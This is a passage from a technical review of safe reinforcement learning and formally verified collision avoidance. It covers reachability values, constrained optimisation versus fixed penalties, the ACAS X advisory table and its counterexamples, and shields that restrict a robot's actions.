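The method starts from a function h(s) that measures how badly a state s breaks the rule. It is positive if the state breaks the rule and zero or negative otherwise. For a car that must stay at least 3 metres from a wall, h can be 3 minus the gap in metres. The reachability value V(s) is the largest h the system will encounter from s onwards, under the policy that keeps this maximum as small as possible. If V(s) is 0 or less, some policy keeps the system within the rule for ever, so these states make up the viability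 kernel.

The value satisfies an equation that links each state to the next one:

V(s) = max{ h(s), min over actions of V(s′) },

where s′ is the state to which the action leads. Suppose the car from the first section is 7 metres from the wall at speed 3. At present h is −4, which means 4 metres to spare. If the car brakes, it can stop 4 metres from the wall, so the next state has a value of −1. If it holds its speed, it will come within 1 metre of the wall even under full braking, and the next state has a value of 2. Accelerating leads to a crash. The best action is to brake, and the value of the present state is the larger of −4 and −1, which is −1. The car can keep the rule with 1 metre to spare, but only if it brakes now.

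A learning algorithm starts with arbitrary estimates of V and repeatedly moves each one towards the right-hand side of the equation, using observed transitions. This spreads the effect of a violation backwards from state to state, as in the numerical calculation of the kernel, but without a grid or a model of the system's motion. In the method of Yu and colleagues, the policy also has to earn reward, so the method learns the value for the actions that the current policy takes instead of assuming the safest ones. It then maximises reward under the constraint that this value is at most 0 at every starting state from which safety is possible.

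Each starting state needs its own multiplier, which a neural network supplies. If a violation is unavoidable from some state, the multiplier there would grow without limit, so the designer caps it at a high number. The reward then hardly matters in that state, and the policy is trained mainly to minimize the worst violation.

To prove that learning converges, Yu and colleagues add a discount factor γ and use the target

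(1 − γ) · h(s) + γ · max{ h(s), V(s′) }.

This brings back the problem of delay. Suppose the car has 4 metres to spare for the next ten steps but will then break the rule by 2 metres and remain 2 metres over, whatever it does. With a discount factor of 0.9, the equation gives a value of −1.9, which wrongly classifies the current state as safe. With 0.99 it gives 1.4, which correctly classifies it as unsafe. The discount factor therefore has to be close to 1 if violations can be many steps away.

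The learned set closely matched the kernel that standard software computed for a simple system with a position, a speed and limited acceleration. The researchers then trained a simulated drone to follow a circle that extended beyond its permitted range of heights. In results averaged over five runs, their method ended with no violations and tracked the circle closely where the limits allowed. A version with a fixed penalty and one with a single multiplier earned more reward but broke the height limits. A fourth method, using a hand-chosen safety function, kept the drone within the limits by flying it back and forth horizontally.

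In three Safety Gym tasks, with Car, Point and Doggo, the method kept to the constraint better than PPO with a multiplier and two methods with hand-chosen safety functions, and earned a similar or higher reward. It still violated the constraint early in training, because it explores up to the edge of the safe set. The proof that it converges assumes a finite number of states, which these robots don't have.

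### When a violation is already unavoidable

Making the worst violation small does not ensure that the system recovers. Suppose the car is 4 metres from the wall at speed 3 and can reverse. It will stop 1 metre from the wall, which breaks the 3-metre rule by 2 metres. From there, the worst violation is 2 metres whether the car stays or backs away, so a policy that minimises only the worst violation may leave the car there.

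Ganai, Gong and colleagues, in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), identified this weakness and instead minimised the discounted sum of the violations. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying 1 metre from the wall for ever gives a sum of 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. Reversing at once gives violations of 2 and 1 metres and then none, for a sum of 2.9. They prove that, in a system without randomness and with a discount factor close enough to 1, the best policy returns to the safe set whenever any policy can, and does so with the smallest possible sum of violations.

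Their method also handles random outcomes, which the method of 2022 did not. It estimates the probability φ(s) that the system will ever break the rule from state s:

φ(s) = 1 if s breaks the rule, otherwise the average of φ(s′) over the possible next states.

If an action leads to a doomed state one time in ten and to a perfectly safe one otherwise, φ is 0.1. The probability that matters is the one under the safest policy, and the algorithm approximates it by learning φ more slowly than the policy. It then maximises

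(1 − φ) · (expected reward) − φ · (expected sum of violations),

subject to the requirement of no violations where they are avoidable. In a safe state the first term dominates and the robot pursues its task. In a doomed state the second dominates and the robot tries to get back.

The estimate of φ also involves a discount factor. If a violation is certain in 50 steps, a factor of 0.99 reduces the estimate from 1 to about 0.6, so the algorithm still gives the task some weight even though the violation is unavoidable.

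Ganai and colleagues compared their method with seven other safety-aware methods on six simulated tasks, two from Safety Gym and two from each of two other groups. Their method generally earned the most reward among the safe methods while keeping violations low. In the task where a two-legged runner had to move fast within a speed limit, it ended with no violations and the highest reward of these methods. In Safety Gym's button task for Point, the 2022 method earned slightly more reward but accumulated over three times as many violations.

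That last result fits poorly with the good record that Yu and colleagues reported. But the tasks were different, and the moving obstacles in the button task make it harder to predict whether a state is safe. Each group also ran the rival methods itself. Both papers rely mainly on training curves as evidence. The newer method did not eliminate violations in every task, and it was sensitive to its settings. When the researchers made the estimate of φ learn ten or a hundred times faster or slower, the robots became too cautious and earned little reward.

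In a further test, two simulated drones had to fly through a tunnel one at a time. The constraints were to avoid the walls, stay more than 0.5 metres apart and, if possible, remain within 0.8 metres of each other for communication. The new method never hit the walls and usually kept the minimum distance. It exceeded the communication limit while one drone waited for the other, as intended, because that limit had a lower priority. The three methods shown for comparison hit the walls.

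### When no fixed penalty gives the right answer

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) also use the Lagrangian method as the main example in a wider argument against fixed penalties. In *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, they argue that a designer with a non-negotiable requirement should state it as a constraint and solve the constrained problem directly. They show with a small example that a fixed penalty may fail whatever its size.

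The task is to choose a number x between 0 and π/2 that minimises the loss cos x while keeping sin x at or below a limit. With a limit of 0.5, the answer is π/6. The penalised version minimises cos x + c · sin x for a fixed coefficient c.

| | Chosen x | Loss, cos x | Limited quantity, sin x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best permitted choice | π/6 | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| Penalty with c below 1 | π/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Penalty with c above 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

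With a coefficient below 1, the system breaks the limit completely, and with one above 1, it stays needlessly far from it. At exactly 1, both extremes are equally good, but π/6 is worse than either. Because of the shape of the trade-off, the curve of cos x + c · sin x bulges upwards between the two ends, so its lowest point is always at an end. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a designer cannot easily check for this in advance, since that would require knowing the trade-off near the limit.

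A plain Lagrangian method does not converge to π/6 either. It needs damping, which makes the multiplier respond to the current violation as well as to past ones. With enough damping, it found the right answer at all eight limits tested, from 0.1 to 0.8.

In reinforcement learning, a policy can also choose at random between two behaviours. Choosing x = 0 half the time and π/2 otherwise gives an average of 0.5 for sin x and an average loss of 0.5, below the earlier 0.87. But half of the choices break the limit by a wide margin, so such a mixture is acceptable only if the requirement concerns the average, as a cost budget does.

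### The cost of tuning

Even if a suitable coefficient exists, finding it can take many training runs. Ramirez and colleagues describe a neural network in which at least half of the parameters had to be zero. A systematic search for the coefficient took seven complete training runs, while a constrained method can reach the target in one.

In a second experiment, a classifier's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70 per cent. The researchers tried 20 fixed coefficients spread over six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of that target. The fourteen smallest gave at most 54 per cent and the six largest at least 75. When the researchers used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for the multiplier, 15 of them reached the target. The classifier's accuracy was then 84 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for the closest fixed coefficient. The researchers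 acknowledge that a finer search between the fourteenth and fifteenth coefficients might have found a suitable one. The multiplier added about 5 per cent to the training time in this experiment and under 2 per cent in the first.

The paper also argues for constraints on grounds of accountability. If a developer changes a limit from 1 per cent to 2, anyone can see that the requirement is weaker. Lowering a penalty coefficient has a similar effect but looks like routine tuning. The argument applies only where there is a definite threshold, and the paper allows penalties for soft preferences. It also notes that a constraint satisfied in training may fail on new data, which is equally true of penalties.

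### Zero tolerated risk

The theorem that a finite penalty can replace a ban on failure is compatible with this position paper because the two concern different requirements. If the limit in the example above is 0 instead of 0.5, the only permitted choice is x = 0, and every coefficient above 1 gives this choice. A requirement of zero lies at the end of the trade-off that large penalties lead to, so the designer has to find only a lower bound for the penalty, not an exact value. Ramirez and colleagues also exempt classical penalty methods, which penalize only violations, from their criticism. A safe policy never incurs a one-off penalty for failure, so such a penalty is closer to those methods than to the weighted sums they criticize.

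A budget of zero is also much stricter than a small positive one. Costs are never negative, so their average can be zero only if violations have probability zero. But the Lagrangian method works poorly with a budget of zero. Its multiplier rises by η · J_c at each update and can never fall, because the average cost can't be negative. Every accidental violation during training therefore permanently raises the penalty. When Ganai and colleagues trained PPO with a multiplier and a budget of zero, the robots had few violations but earned almost no reward. In their own method, φ largely removes doomed states' contribution to the multiplier, so violations that no policy could have prevented affect the penalty much less.

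### Charging only for episodes over the limit

An ordinary multiplier penalizes every unsafe step, even in an episode that stays within the budget. In *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (2024), Jiang, Mai and colleagues proposed penalizing only episodes that exceed the budget. They add the cost accumulated so far to the state, so that a robot that has already taken 24 unsafe steps can act more cautiously than one that has taken none.

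The robot keeps its full reward R if an episode's total cost D stays within the limit, and receives R − λ · D otherwise. It receives the penalty for all costs so far in the step in which it passes the limit. Each further cost is penalized as it occurs, so the robot still has a reason to stop breaking the rule after passing the limit.

The paper illustrates the difference with three routes and a cost limit of 4. Two of the routes earn 8 points at a cost of 5, and the third earns 3 points at a cost of 3. The policy must choose each route at least 10 per cent of the time. With an ordinary multiplier λ, the first two routes score 8 − 5λ and the third scores 3 − 3λ, so the policy prefers the third only when λ exceeds 2.5. If the penalty applies only to episodes over the limit, the third route keeps its 3 points and λ has to exceed only 1.

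Both methods then choose the lower-cost route 80 per cent of the time, for an average reward of 4 and an average cost of 3.4 (the paper prints 3.8, which does not follow from its own figures). A policy that chose it half the time would earn an average reward of 5.5 at an average cost of exactly 4. Penalising only the episodes that exceed the limit therefore reaches a permitted policy with a smaller penalty, but not the best policy that the average budget allows.

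Jiang and colleagues prove that, above a certain penalty, every optimal policy keeps its average cost within the limit. That penalty is the reward given up by never exceeding the limit, divided by the gap between the limit and the average cost of episodes that stay within it. If a policy can incur a cost equal to the limit in every episode, the gap is zero and the formula gives no finite value. As the penalty approaches infinity, the method approaches a ban on any episode over the limit. It would then reject the policy with 500 unsafe steps in every twentieth episode, which the average budget of 25 accepted.

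The accumulated cost includes only what the robot has incurred so far, and the robot must still learn how much more it will be unable to avoid. Yu and colleagues note that the reachability value can cover this case too, if h measures the amount by which the total cost exceeds the budget. A robot that needs five more steps to leave a hazard but has only three unsafe steps left would then be outside the safe set, although it has not yet exceeded its budget.

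## ACAS X: a collision-avoidance table optimised with penalties

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed ACAS X, a system that warns airline pilots of a possible collision and tells them how to avoid it. Its designers put a large penalty on a near-collision and a small one on every alert, then computed in advance a table of the best advice for a large grid of positions and speeds. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), written with FAA funding, identifies the states in which each piece of advice is certain to prevent a collision and compares them with the table. This comparison tests whether a policy optimised with penalties keeps the system in states from which it can still avoid failure.

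### The table and its scores

The FAA began developing TCAS, the predecessor of ACAS X, in the 1970s after a series of mid-air collisions. TCAS prevented many more, but in 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS and air traffic control had given conflicting instructions. ACAS X, like TCAS, gives only vertical advice. When another aircraft, the intruder, comes too close, ACAS X can issue an advisory not to climb, for example, or to descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more. It has 16 such advisories for encounters with one intruder, and a "clear of conflict" message for when no action is needed. ACAS X is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and these states are the failure set.

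The designers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, with estimated probabilities that each aircraft will climb, descend or turn. The score of advisory a in state s is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + expected value of [ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ],

where s′ is the next state. The reward r is a large negative number for a near mid-air collision and a small negative number for an alert. Dynamic programming solves this equation by working backwards, so a near mid-air collision also lowers the scores of the earlier decisions that lead to it. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between the scores at the nearest grid points and issues the advisory with the highest score. It sometimes corrects the scores for matters outside the table, such as the distance to the ground.

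### Why alerts have a cost

If alerts carried no penalty, the best policy would be to warn the pilot whenever a warning reduced the risk at all. Pilots would not accept a system that interrupted them so often. Suppose the penalty is 10,000 points for a near mid-air collision and 1 point for an alert. ACAS X then issues an alert only if doing so lowers the probability of a near mid-air collision by more than 1 in 10,000. Waiting can be the better choice because the intruder may level off or turn away without an alert.

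The theorem that a large enough penalty produces a safe policy does not apply here, because pilots' behaviour is uncertain and some risk may remain under every advisory. The two penalties therefore determine how the system trades risk against alerts.

### The safe region of one advisory

Jeannin and colleagues first defined a safe region for each advisory, rather than trying to prove the table correct directly. This region is the set of states from which following the advisory forever prevents a near mid-air collision. They then proved this property with KeYmaera X, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof.

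A simplified case shows how they found the regions. A pilot in level flight receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, which is 25 feet per second. The model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more, about 8 feet per second squared, until the aircraft reaches this speed. If the pilot reacts at once, this takes 3.1 seconds and the aircraft gains 39 feet. From then on, its height gain after t seconds is at least

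25t − 39 feet.

The pilot may climb faster than this but not more slowly, so every permitted flight path lies on or above this one.

Suppose the intruder is also in level flight, 6,000 feet ahead, and the gap closes at 500 feet per second. The two aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally from second 11 to second 13. By second 11, the climbing aircraft has gained at least 236 feet. It must be more than 100 feet above the intruder by then, so the advisory is safe if the intruder started less than 136 feet above the climbing aircraft. If the intruder started 150 feet above, the slowest permitted climb would leave only 86 feet between them.

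A slow reaction uses up most of this margin. If the pilot flies level for five seconds before responding, the aircraft climbs only 111 feet by second 11, and the advisory is safe only if the intruder started less than 11 feet above. The verified model is stricter because it also allows for the pilot accelerating in the wrong direction during the delay.

An advisory to climb is safe if, at every future moment when the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally, the lowest permitted flight path is more than 100 feet above the intruder. Checking every future moment for billions of states would take too long, so Jeannin and colleagues derived inequalities that involve only the current state and proved them equivalent to the original condition.

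The proofs assume that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed and doesn't respond to the encounter, that the pilot's own aircraft does not turn, and that the system knows all positions and speeds exactly. The designers of ACAS X assume that the pilot responds within five seconds to a first advisory and within three to a stronger one. The comparisons with the table used several response delays.

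### Safeable advisories and the viability kernel

The developers of ACAS X objected that this definition was too strict for practical use. Early in an encounter, ACAS X often issues no advisory or a mild one such as "do not climb", because it can issue a stronger one later if necessary. Such an advisory often fails the test when it is judged as if it were final, and the developers regarded many of these failures as false alarms.

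Jeannin and colleagues responded by defining an advisory as safeable if it is safe or if later advisories can still make it safe. In the example with the intruder 150 feet above, the advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute is not safe. But ACAS X can strengthen it to 2,500 feet per minute after five seconds, for which the model assumes an acceleration of at least a third of gravity. If the pilot again reacts at once, the aircraft has gained 323 feet by second 11 and passes 173 feet above the intruder. The stronger climb must begin within about nine seconds of the first advisory. After that, no advisory is guaranteed to keep the aircraft apart.

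The states in which at least one advisory is safeable correspond to the viability kernel, and a rule to issue only safeable advisories is a one-step check against it. This is the stricter kernel used for systems with disturbances, because the advisories must work for every permitted pilot response. The safe regions are smaller than the safeable ones because they are defined using only a single advisory.

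The calculated region approximates this kernel. The calculation follows the lowest and highest permitted flight paths for the first few seconds, then tests whether the strongest advisory in the same direction would work from the lowest path, or the strongest one in the opposite direction from the highest. ACAS X chooses the second advisory after detecting the pilot's response to the first, so it can resolve some encounters that fail this test. Jeannin and colleagues proved that no near mid-air collision occurs while every advisory is safeable. They expected that a safeable advisory would always be available at the next decision, but did not prove this formally.

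### Comparing the table with the regions

The researchers tested a development version of ACAS X called run 13. Its grid has 45 relative altitudes, 25 vertical speeds for each aircraft, 101 horizontal distances, 187 closing speeds, 37 angles and 33 values for the previous advisory and whether the pilot was following it. Together these make 648,591,384,375 states. In each state, the researchers checked the highest-scoring advisory against its region. They counted a state as a counterexample only if this advisory failed and another would have passed. The comparison for the 2016 paper took about eight days on a cluster with 480 processor cores.

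An earlier paper, *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015), reported a first comparison using only the safe regions. The ranges in the table cover 16 combinations of assumptions about the pilot's reaction time and acceleration.

| Comparison | States | Counterexamples | No advisory passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, safe, 3-second delay | 648.6 billion | 15.2 billion | Not listed separately |
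| 2016, safe | about 196 billion | 14.8 to 15.5 billion | 10.4 to 13.5 billion |
| 2016, safeable | 648.6 billion | 0.03 to 0.90 billion | 11.0 to 14.2 billion |

The 2015 paper reports that 97.7 per cent of states were "safe or unresolvable". The share of safe states is smaller, because this figure includes states in which no advisory passes, such as when two aircraft are flying head-on at the same height and are already too close. The 2016 comparison of safe regions covered only states in which no advisory was in force. Subtracting the counterexamples and the unresolvable states leaves about 85 to 87 per cent in which the table's advice was safe on its own. These percentages count common and rare encounters equally, so they don't measure the probability of an accident.

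Allowing for later advisories removed most of the counterexamples, leaving at most 0.14 per cent of the table. The number left depended heavily on how the pilot might behave. When the pilot began to follow the first advisory after five seconds and the second one two seconds later, there were 32 million counterexamples if the pilot hardly accelerated before responding, and 899 million if the pilot could accelerate at up to 0.5 g. Jeannin and colleagues acknowledge that such strong acceleration during the delay may be unrealistic.

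### Advice that causes a near-collision

In one counterexample from the 2016 paper, an aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute. The intruder is 4,000 feet ahead and 600 feet above, descending at 1,500 feet per minute, and the horizontal gap closes at 200 feet per second. If neither pilot does anything, the aircraft reach the same height after about 10 seconds, when they are still nearly 2,000 feet apart. They are within 500 feet of each other horizontally from second 17.5 to second 22.5, and the climbing aircraft is more than 400 feet above the intruder throughout.

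ACAS X issues an advisory not to climb. If the pilot responds immediately, the aircraft levels off after 4 seconds, having climbed only 68 feet. The intruder keeps descending and is 95 feet above the aircraft at second 17.5 and 32 feet above it at second 20. The advisory therefore causes a near mid-air collision in an encounter that would otherwise have been a safe crossing.

The first advisory fails the test for safe advisories but leaves time for a later one to correct it. If ACAS X tells the pilot to descend at 1,500 feet per minute 10 seconds after the first advisory, the aircraft stay about 240 feet apart vertically, or nearly 120 feet if the pilot takes five seconds to react. The ACAS X team had already found the same behaviour in simulations and was correcting it in a later version. In a similar case in the 2015 paper, the developers traced the problem largely to inaccurate estimates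 of when the aircraft would be close horizontally, and began to improve those estimates.

Another counterexample is more serious because later advisories cannot correct it. The intruder is 1,500 feet away, 300 feet above and descending at 3,000 feet per minute, while the pilot's aircraft descends at 2,000. The horizontal gap closes at 90 feet per second. ACAS X tells the pilot to maintain the descent. The fastest descent it can advise later is 2,500 feet per minute, so the intruder would still come closer vertically by about 8 feet per second. In this test, the pilot begins to follow the first advisory after five seconds and can begin to follow a different one only two seconds later, when it is also too late to climb. An immediate instruction to climb, or even not to descend, would have kept a safe outcome possible.

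### The 2017 analysis

Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues (2017), in *Formally Verified Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Aircraft Dynamics*, relaxed the assumption that the intruder flies straight. Their method calculates the periods in which the two aircraft could be within 500 feet horizontally, then the highest and lowest altitudes that each could reach in those periods. The encounter is safe if these ranges stay more than 100 feet apart. The method can therefore handle turns, intruders that change their vertical speed and encounters in which both aircraft carry ACAS X.

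According to the paper, the method was used to evaluate Run 15, the final version of ACAS X, but the reported results come from a prototype and cover only 589,560 selected states. Both aircraft carried the system and flew straight horizontally, and the pilots responded to a first advisory after five seconds and to later ones after three. The researchers found 29,295 safeable counterexamples. When they ran these through full simulations, ACAS X created a near mid-air collision in 3,301.

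In all 3,301 cases, the horizontal gap closed slowly, at between 10 and 200 feet per second. At 100 feet per second, the aircraft can remain within 500 feet of each other horizontally for 10 seconds, and they must stay apart vertically throughout. Kouskoulas and colleagues concluded that the system's assumptions about how long this period lasts were wrong, and reported that the developers were working on the problem for the final version.

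In one such case, the intruder was descending at 8,500 feet per minute and the pilot's aircraft at 2,500. ACAS X instructed the intruder to keep its vertical speed and the pilot's aircraft not to descend, and they came within 16 feet of each other vertically. Swapping the two instructions would have kept them safely apart.

### Penalties, grid error and interpolation

Some of the unsafe advice results from the penalty on alerts. Jeannin and colleagues explain that the designers tolerate some advisories that are unsafe on their own because ACAS X can issue a stronger one later. A larger penalty for near mid-air collisions would produce earlier alerts, but also more that turn out to be unnecessary.

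Changing the penalties does not correct errors in the model of the encounter. If the model underestimates how long the aircraft will be close together, it also underestimates the risk, so the optimisation multiplies the penalty by too low a probability. The grid introduces further errors. Its points are 50 feet apart vertically near the pilot's own altitude, but the outermost step is 4,000 feet, so a single score there represents very different encounters.

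Interpolation can change the advice between grid points. Suppose the scores at two neighbouring points are as follows.

| Advisory | First point | Second point | Halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Descend | −10 | 0 | −5 |
| Maintain | −4 | −4 | −4 |

Climbing has the highest score at the first grid point and descending at the second, but "maintain" has the highest score halfway between them. That advice could be unsafe even if the advice at both grid points is safe. The 2015 and 2016 comparisons tested only grid points, so they don't show whether such errors occur. None of the three papers reports how many counterexamples came from the penalties and how many from the model or the grid. All three concern development versions, so their figures do not describe the table in any system now in service.

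### Three ways to use the safe regions

In 2015, Jeannin and colleagues were discussing with the developers how to combine the table with the safe regions. The optimisation could give a very low score to any advisory outside its safe region. This would penalise the unsafe advisory itself as well as any collision that followed, but the designers would have to choose the size of the penalty.

ACAS X could instead use a shield, which would check the final advisory and replace it if it is unsafe. This gives a formal guarantee as long as the model's assumptions hold, but it requires an additional component. ACAS X could also use the safe regions as one of the corrections it makes to its scores in flight. This option would be the easiest to add to the existing software, but the designers would again have to decide how large the correction should be.

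### A neural network in place of the table

A large table may not fit in an aircraft computer's memory, but a neural network can approximate it in much less space. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues tested this idea in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019), using VerticalCAS, a simplified open-source system loosely based on an early prototype of ACAS X. They trained nine small networks, one for each possible previous advisory, to reproduce the scores in the VerticalCAS table.

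They then took the states in which one advisory is not safeable but another would be, and divided them into 42,032 small slices. For each slice, a program called Reluplex either finds a state in which the network gives the unsafe advisory or proves that there is none. Unlike the comparisons at grid points, this check covers every state in the slice. Reluplex found counterexamples in 3,957 slices, or 9.4 per cent (the paper prints 9.14). In about two-thirds of them, the network gave no alert when one was needed.

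Because alerts are penalised, the original table also tended to return "clear of conflict" when a near mid-air collision was imminent and unavoidable. The collision penalty was then the same whatever the advice, so not alerting gave the best score. Julian and colleagues corrected this by using the advice for six seconds before the loss of horizontal separation whenever less time remained.

Many other counterexamples lay at the boundary between two advisories. In some places, the states that require a climb and those that require a descent meet at a single point, so the network would have to switch advisories exactly there. A network that only approximates the table can't do this reliably. Julian and colleagues suggested testing only states in which at least two advisories are safeable. That would make a proof easier, but it would leave out the states in which only one advisory still works,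 where a wrong one is most dangerous.

The study did not include a delay in the pilot's response. It also did not test whether the original table gave the same unsafe advice, so it does not show how many of the errors came from replacing the table with a network.

### An intruder that manoeuvres

Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, treated the encounter as a game between two pilots. The intruder's pilot may unintentionally make a manoeuvre that interferes with the other pilot's. The researchers asked whether the pilot who receives the advisory can avoid a near mid-air collision whatever the intruder does.

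In the version with vertical manoeuvres, the intruder can accelerate up or down by at most c and can change its acceleration as often as it likes. The other pilot has to choose an acceleration without knowing the intruder's. The winning strategy is to accelerate in the advised direction by

a + c,

where a is the minimum acceleration that the original model assumes. If the intruder accelerates in the same direction as hard as it can, the aircraft still separate with a relative acceleration of a. When the relative vertical speed reaches its target, the pilot reduces the acceleration to c, which is enough to keep the intruder from catching up. The safe region from the earlier work therefore remains valid, provided that the advisory specifies a vertical speed relative to the intruder. Later models in the paper allow the intruder to manoeuvre horizontally and the system to issue further advisories.

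For this protection, the pilot has to accelerate at three-eighths of gravity instead of a quarter if the intruder can accelerate at an eighth. The proof also requires that the pilot's aircraft can accelerate at a + c or more, so it does not cover two equally manoeuvrable aircraft if the intruder may use its full capability.

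## Shields on a simulated street map: one step ahead and further ahead

A short formula gives the winning strategy in the two-pilot game at the end of the last section. Most systems have no such formula, but if the number of states is finite, a computer can find the safe actions by elimination. The resulting list of permitted actions for each state is a shield.

### Computing a shield by elimination

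Suppose a delivery robot moves between five junctions, A to E, and F stands for a collision. At each junction, it can turn left or right. Where the table gives two destinations, other traffic determines which one it reaches.

| Junction | Turn left | Turn right |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | C |
| B | A | C or D |
| C | D | A |
| D | E | A or E |
| E | F | A or F |

The calculation starts by removing F. In each round it removes every junction at which both turns may lead to something already removed.

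- In the first round it removes E, where a left turn leads to F and a right turn may do so.
- In the second round it removes D, where a left turn leads to E and a right turn may do so.
- In the third round it removes nothing. At C the robot can still turn right to A, and at B it can still turn left to A.

The robot can stay among A, B and C forever. The shield permits both turns at A, only the left turn at B and only the right turn at C. A check for collisions one step ahead would also permit the left turn at C and both turns at D, and would then permit no turn at E.

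The method resembles the numerical calculation of the viability kernel in the first section, except that an action now counts as unsafe if any of its possible outcomes is unsafe. The right turn at B may lead to C, which is harmless, but the shield blocks it because it may also lead to D. The shield must do this to guarantee safety, because unfavourable traffic can cause a collision from E in one move and from D in two, whatever the robot does.

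When a program removes D, it needs to look only at the streets leading into D, rather than go through every state in every round. It strikes out those turns and checks whether the junctions they start from have any turn left. It can strike out each turn only once, so the calculation must end.

Cano and colleagues distinguish two kinds of shield that use the same calculation. A pre-shield gives the policy a list of permitted actions before it chooses. A post-shield lets the policy choose freely and replaces the action if it is not on the list.

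### Why limits on acceleration and jerk need memory

The car in the first section had its speed written into its state. Cano and colleagues start from positions alone and derive the rest from past positions. If s_t is the position after t seconds, then

speed = s_t − s_{t−1}

acceleration = s_t − 2s_{t−1} + s_{t−2}

jerk = s_t − 3s_{t−1} + 3s_{t−2} − s_{t−3}.

Jerk is the change in acceleration, and too much of it can injure passengers. A limit of order k depends on k + 1 consecutive positions. A limit on speed has order 1, one on acceleration order 2, and one on jerk order 3.

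Suppose a car is travelling steadily at 6 metres per second, cannot reverse, and can slow by at most 3 metres per second each second. Its speed can fall to 3 and then to 0, so it stops within 3 metres. If its acceleration can also change by no more than 1 from one second to the next, braking has to build up and then ease off. Its speed then falls to 5, 3, 1 and 0, and it needs 9 metres to stop. A second car at the same place and speed, but which slowed by 2 metres per second in the previous second, can brake harder at once. Its speed falls to 3, 1 and 0, and it needs only 4 metres.

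At 7 metres from a wall, the second car can stop within the limits but the first cannot. Their positions and speeds are identical, so a shield needs the previous acceleration to distinguish them, which requires storing three positions.

Cano and colleagues prove that k remembered states are always enough for a limit of order k, because the limit involves k + 1 states and the last is the next position under consideration. They also prove that fewer are not always enough for orders of 2 and above. The second proof uses a game in which the controller sees a 0 or a 1, passes through k − 1 identical cells, and must then repeat the number. With only k − 1 remembered states, a shield has only the identical cells in memory when it must decide, so it cannot tell which number the controller saw. The game was built for this proof, and a particular limit on jerk may need less memory.

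Memory makes the calculation much larger. A grid of 41 by 41 positions has 1,681 states but about 4.8 billion sequences of three states. Most of these involve impossible jumps. If a car can move at most 5 cells in each direction per step, and never backwards, at most about 2.2 million sequences remain.

The researchers compared three programs on a laptop, with a limit of 60 seconds. On this grid, with limits on speed, acceleration and jerk, the basic program, which stores four positions, took 39.7 seconds and used 2.4 gigabytes of memory. The second stores three positions, and took 1.9 seconds and used 220 megabytes. The third took 1.4 seconds. It solves the problem first for speed, then for acceleration, then for jerk, and at each level discards sequences that failed at the previous level.

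The third method helps most when the lower limits rule out a lot. On a grid of 541 by 121 positions with a further limit on the change in jerk, it finished in 24 seconds, while the other two ran out of time. When the lower limits ruled out little, it was sometimes slightly slower than the second method. With a top speed of 16 cells per step on the large grid instead of 12, and slightly looser limits, none of the three methods finished. The guarantee applies only to movement on the grid, and Cano and colleagues leave open how such a shield affects a vehicle that moves continuously.

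### Shields that allow some risk

If a robot can slip on any tile, however rarely, a shield that rules out every possible accident may block nearly everything. A probabilistic shield permits actions whose risk is low enough. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action as the probability of eventually failing if the system takes it and then behaves as safely as possible:

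risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · (lowest achievable probability of failure from s′).

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. The shield permits an action if its risk is at or below a threshold. If no action qualifies, it permits the least risky ones. Because the definition of risk includes the lowest risk achievable later, a single-step comparison accounts for the whole future, as a one-step check against the viability kernel does. Computing the risk requires a model with all the probabilities.

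Pranger and Könighofer tested this on a small grid where the agent could slip into lava. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 point for falling into the lava. With shield thresholds of 1 and 0.1 per cent, it soon earned high rewards and had few accidents. Without a shield, it learned to reach the goal fairly well but kept falling into the lava throughout training, despite the penalty. In a second grid, where an adversary patrolled, the unshielded agent never learned to avoid capture. Each result is an average of five runs. Pranger and Könighofer note that their software is limited to small state spaces.

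A threshold for each action does not limit the risk of a whole episode, because small risks accumulate. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out that the standard probabilistic shields give no guarantee about the total risk, and prove that any shield that guarantees a limit on it must also block some safe policies.

The proof uses an example in which a coin toss sends a car down one of two roads, and on each road the car can take a safe action or one that causes a crash. The total risk may not exceed 50 per cent. A policy that crashes on only one of the roads is within the limit, but a policy that crashes on both is certain to crash. On either road, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done on the other. If it permits the fatal action on both roads, it permits the policy that always crashes, and if it blocks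 the action on either road, it interferes with a policy that was within the limit. The same difficulty arises for every limit strictly between 0 and 100 per cent. With a limit of 0 it disappears, and the elimination method gives a shield that is both safe and as permissive as possible.

Heck and colleagues propose several compromises. An optimistic shield counts the extra risk the policy has taken so far and assumes the safest behaviour on every path not taken. It never blocks a safe policy, but the total risk can exceed the limit. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst behaviour on those paths. It keeps the total risk within the limit, but in the experiments it permitted little more than a shield that allows no avoidable risk.

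Other shields fall between these two. They stay within the limit but would break it if they permitted anything more. In the example with two roads, one such shield permits the fatal action on the first road and blocks it on the second. To build one, the program starts with the strictest shield and goes through recorded decisions one at a time. It permits a decision only if the most dangerous policy that the enlarged shield would allow still stays within the limit. The order of the decisions matters because a useless risk permitted early can use up the allowance for a useful one.

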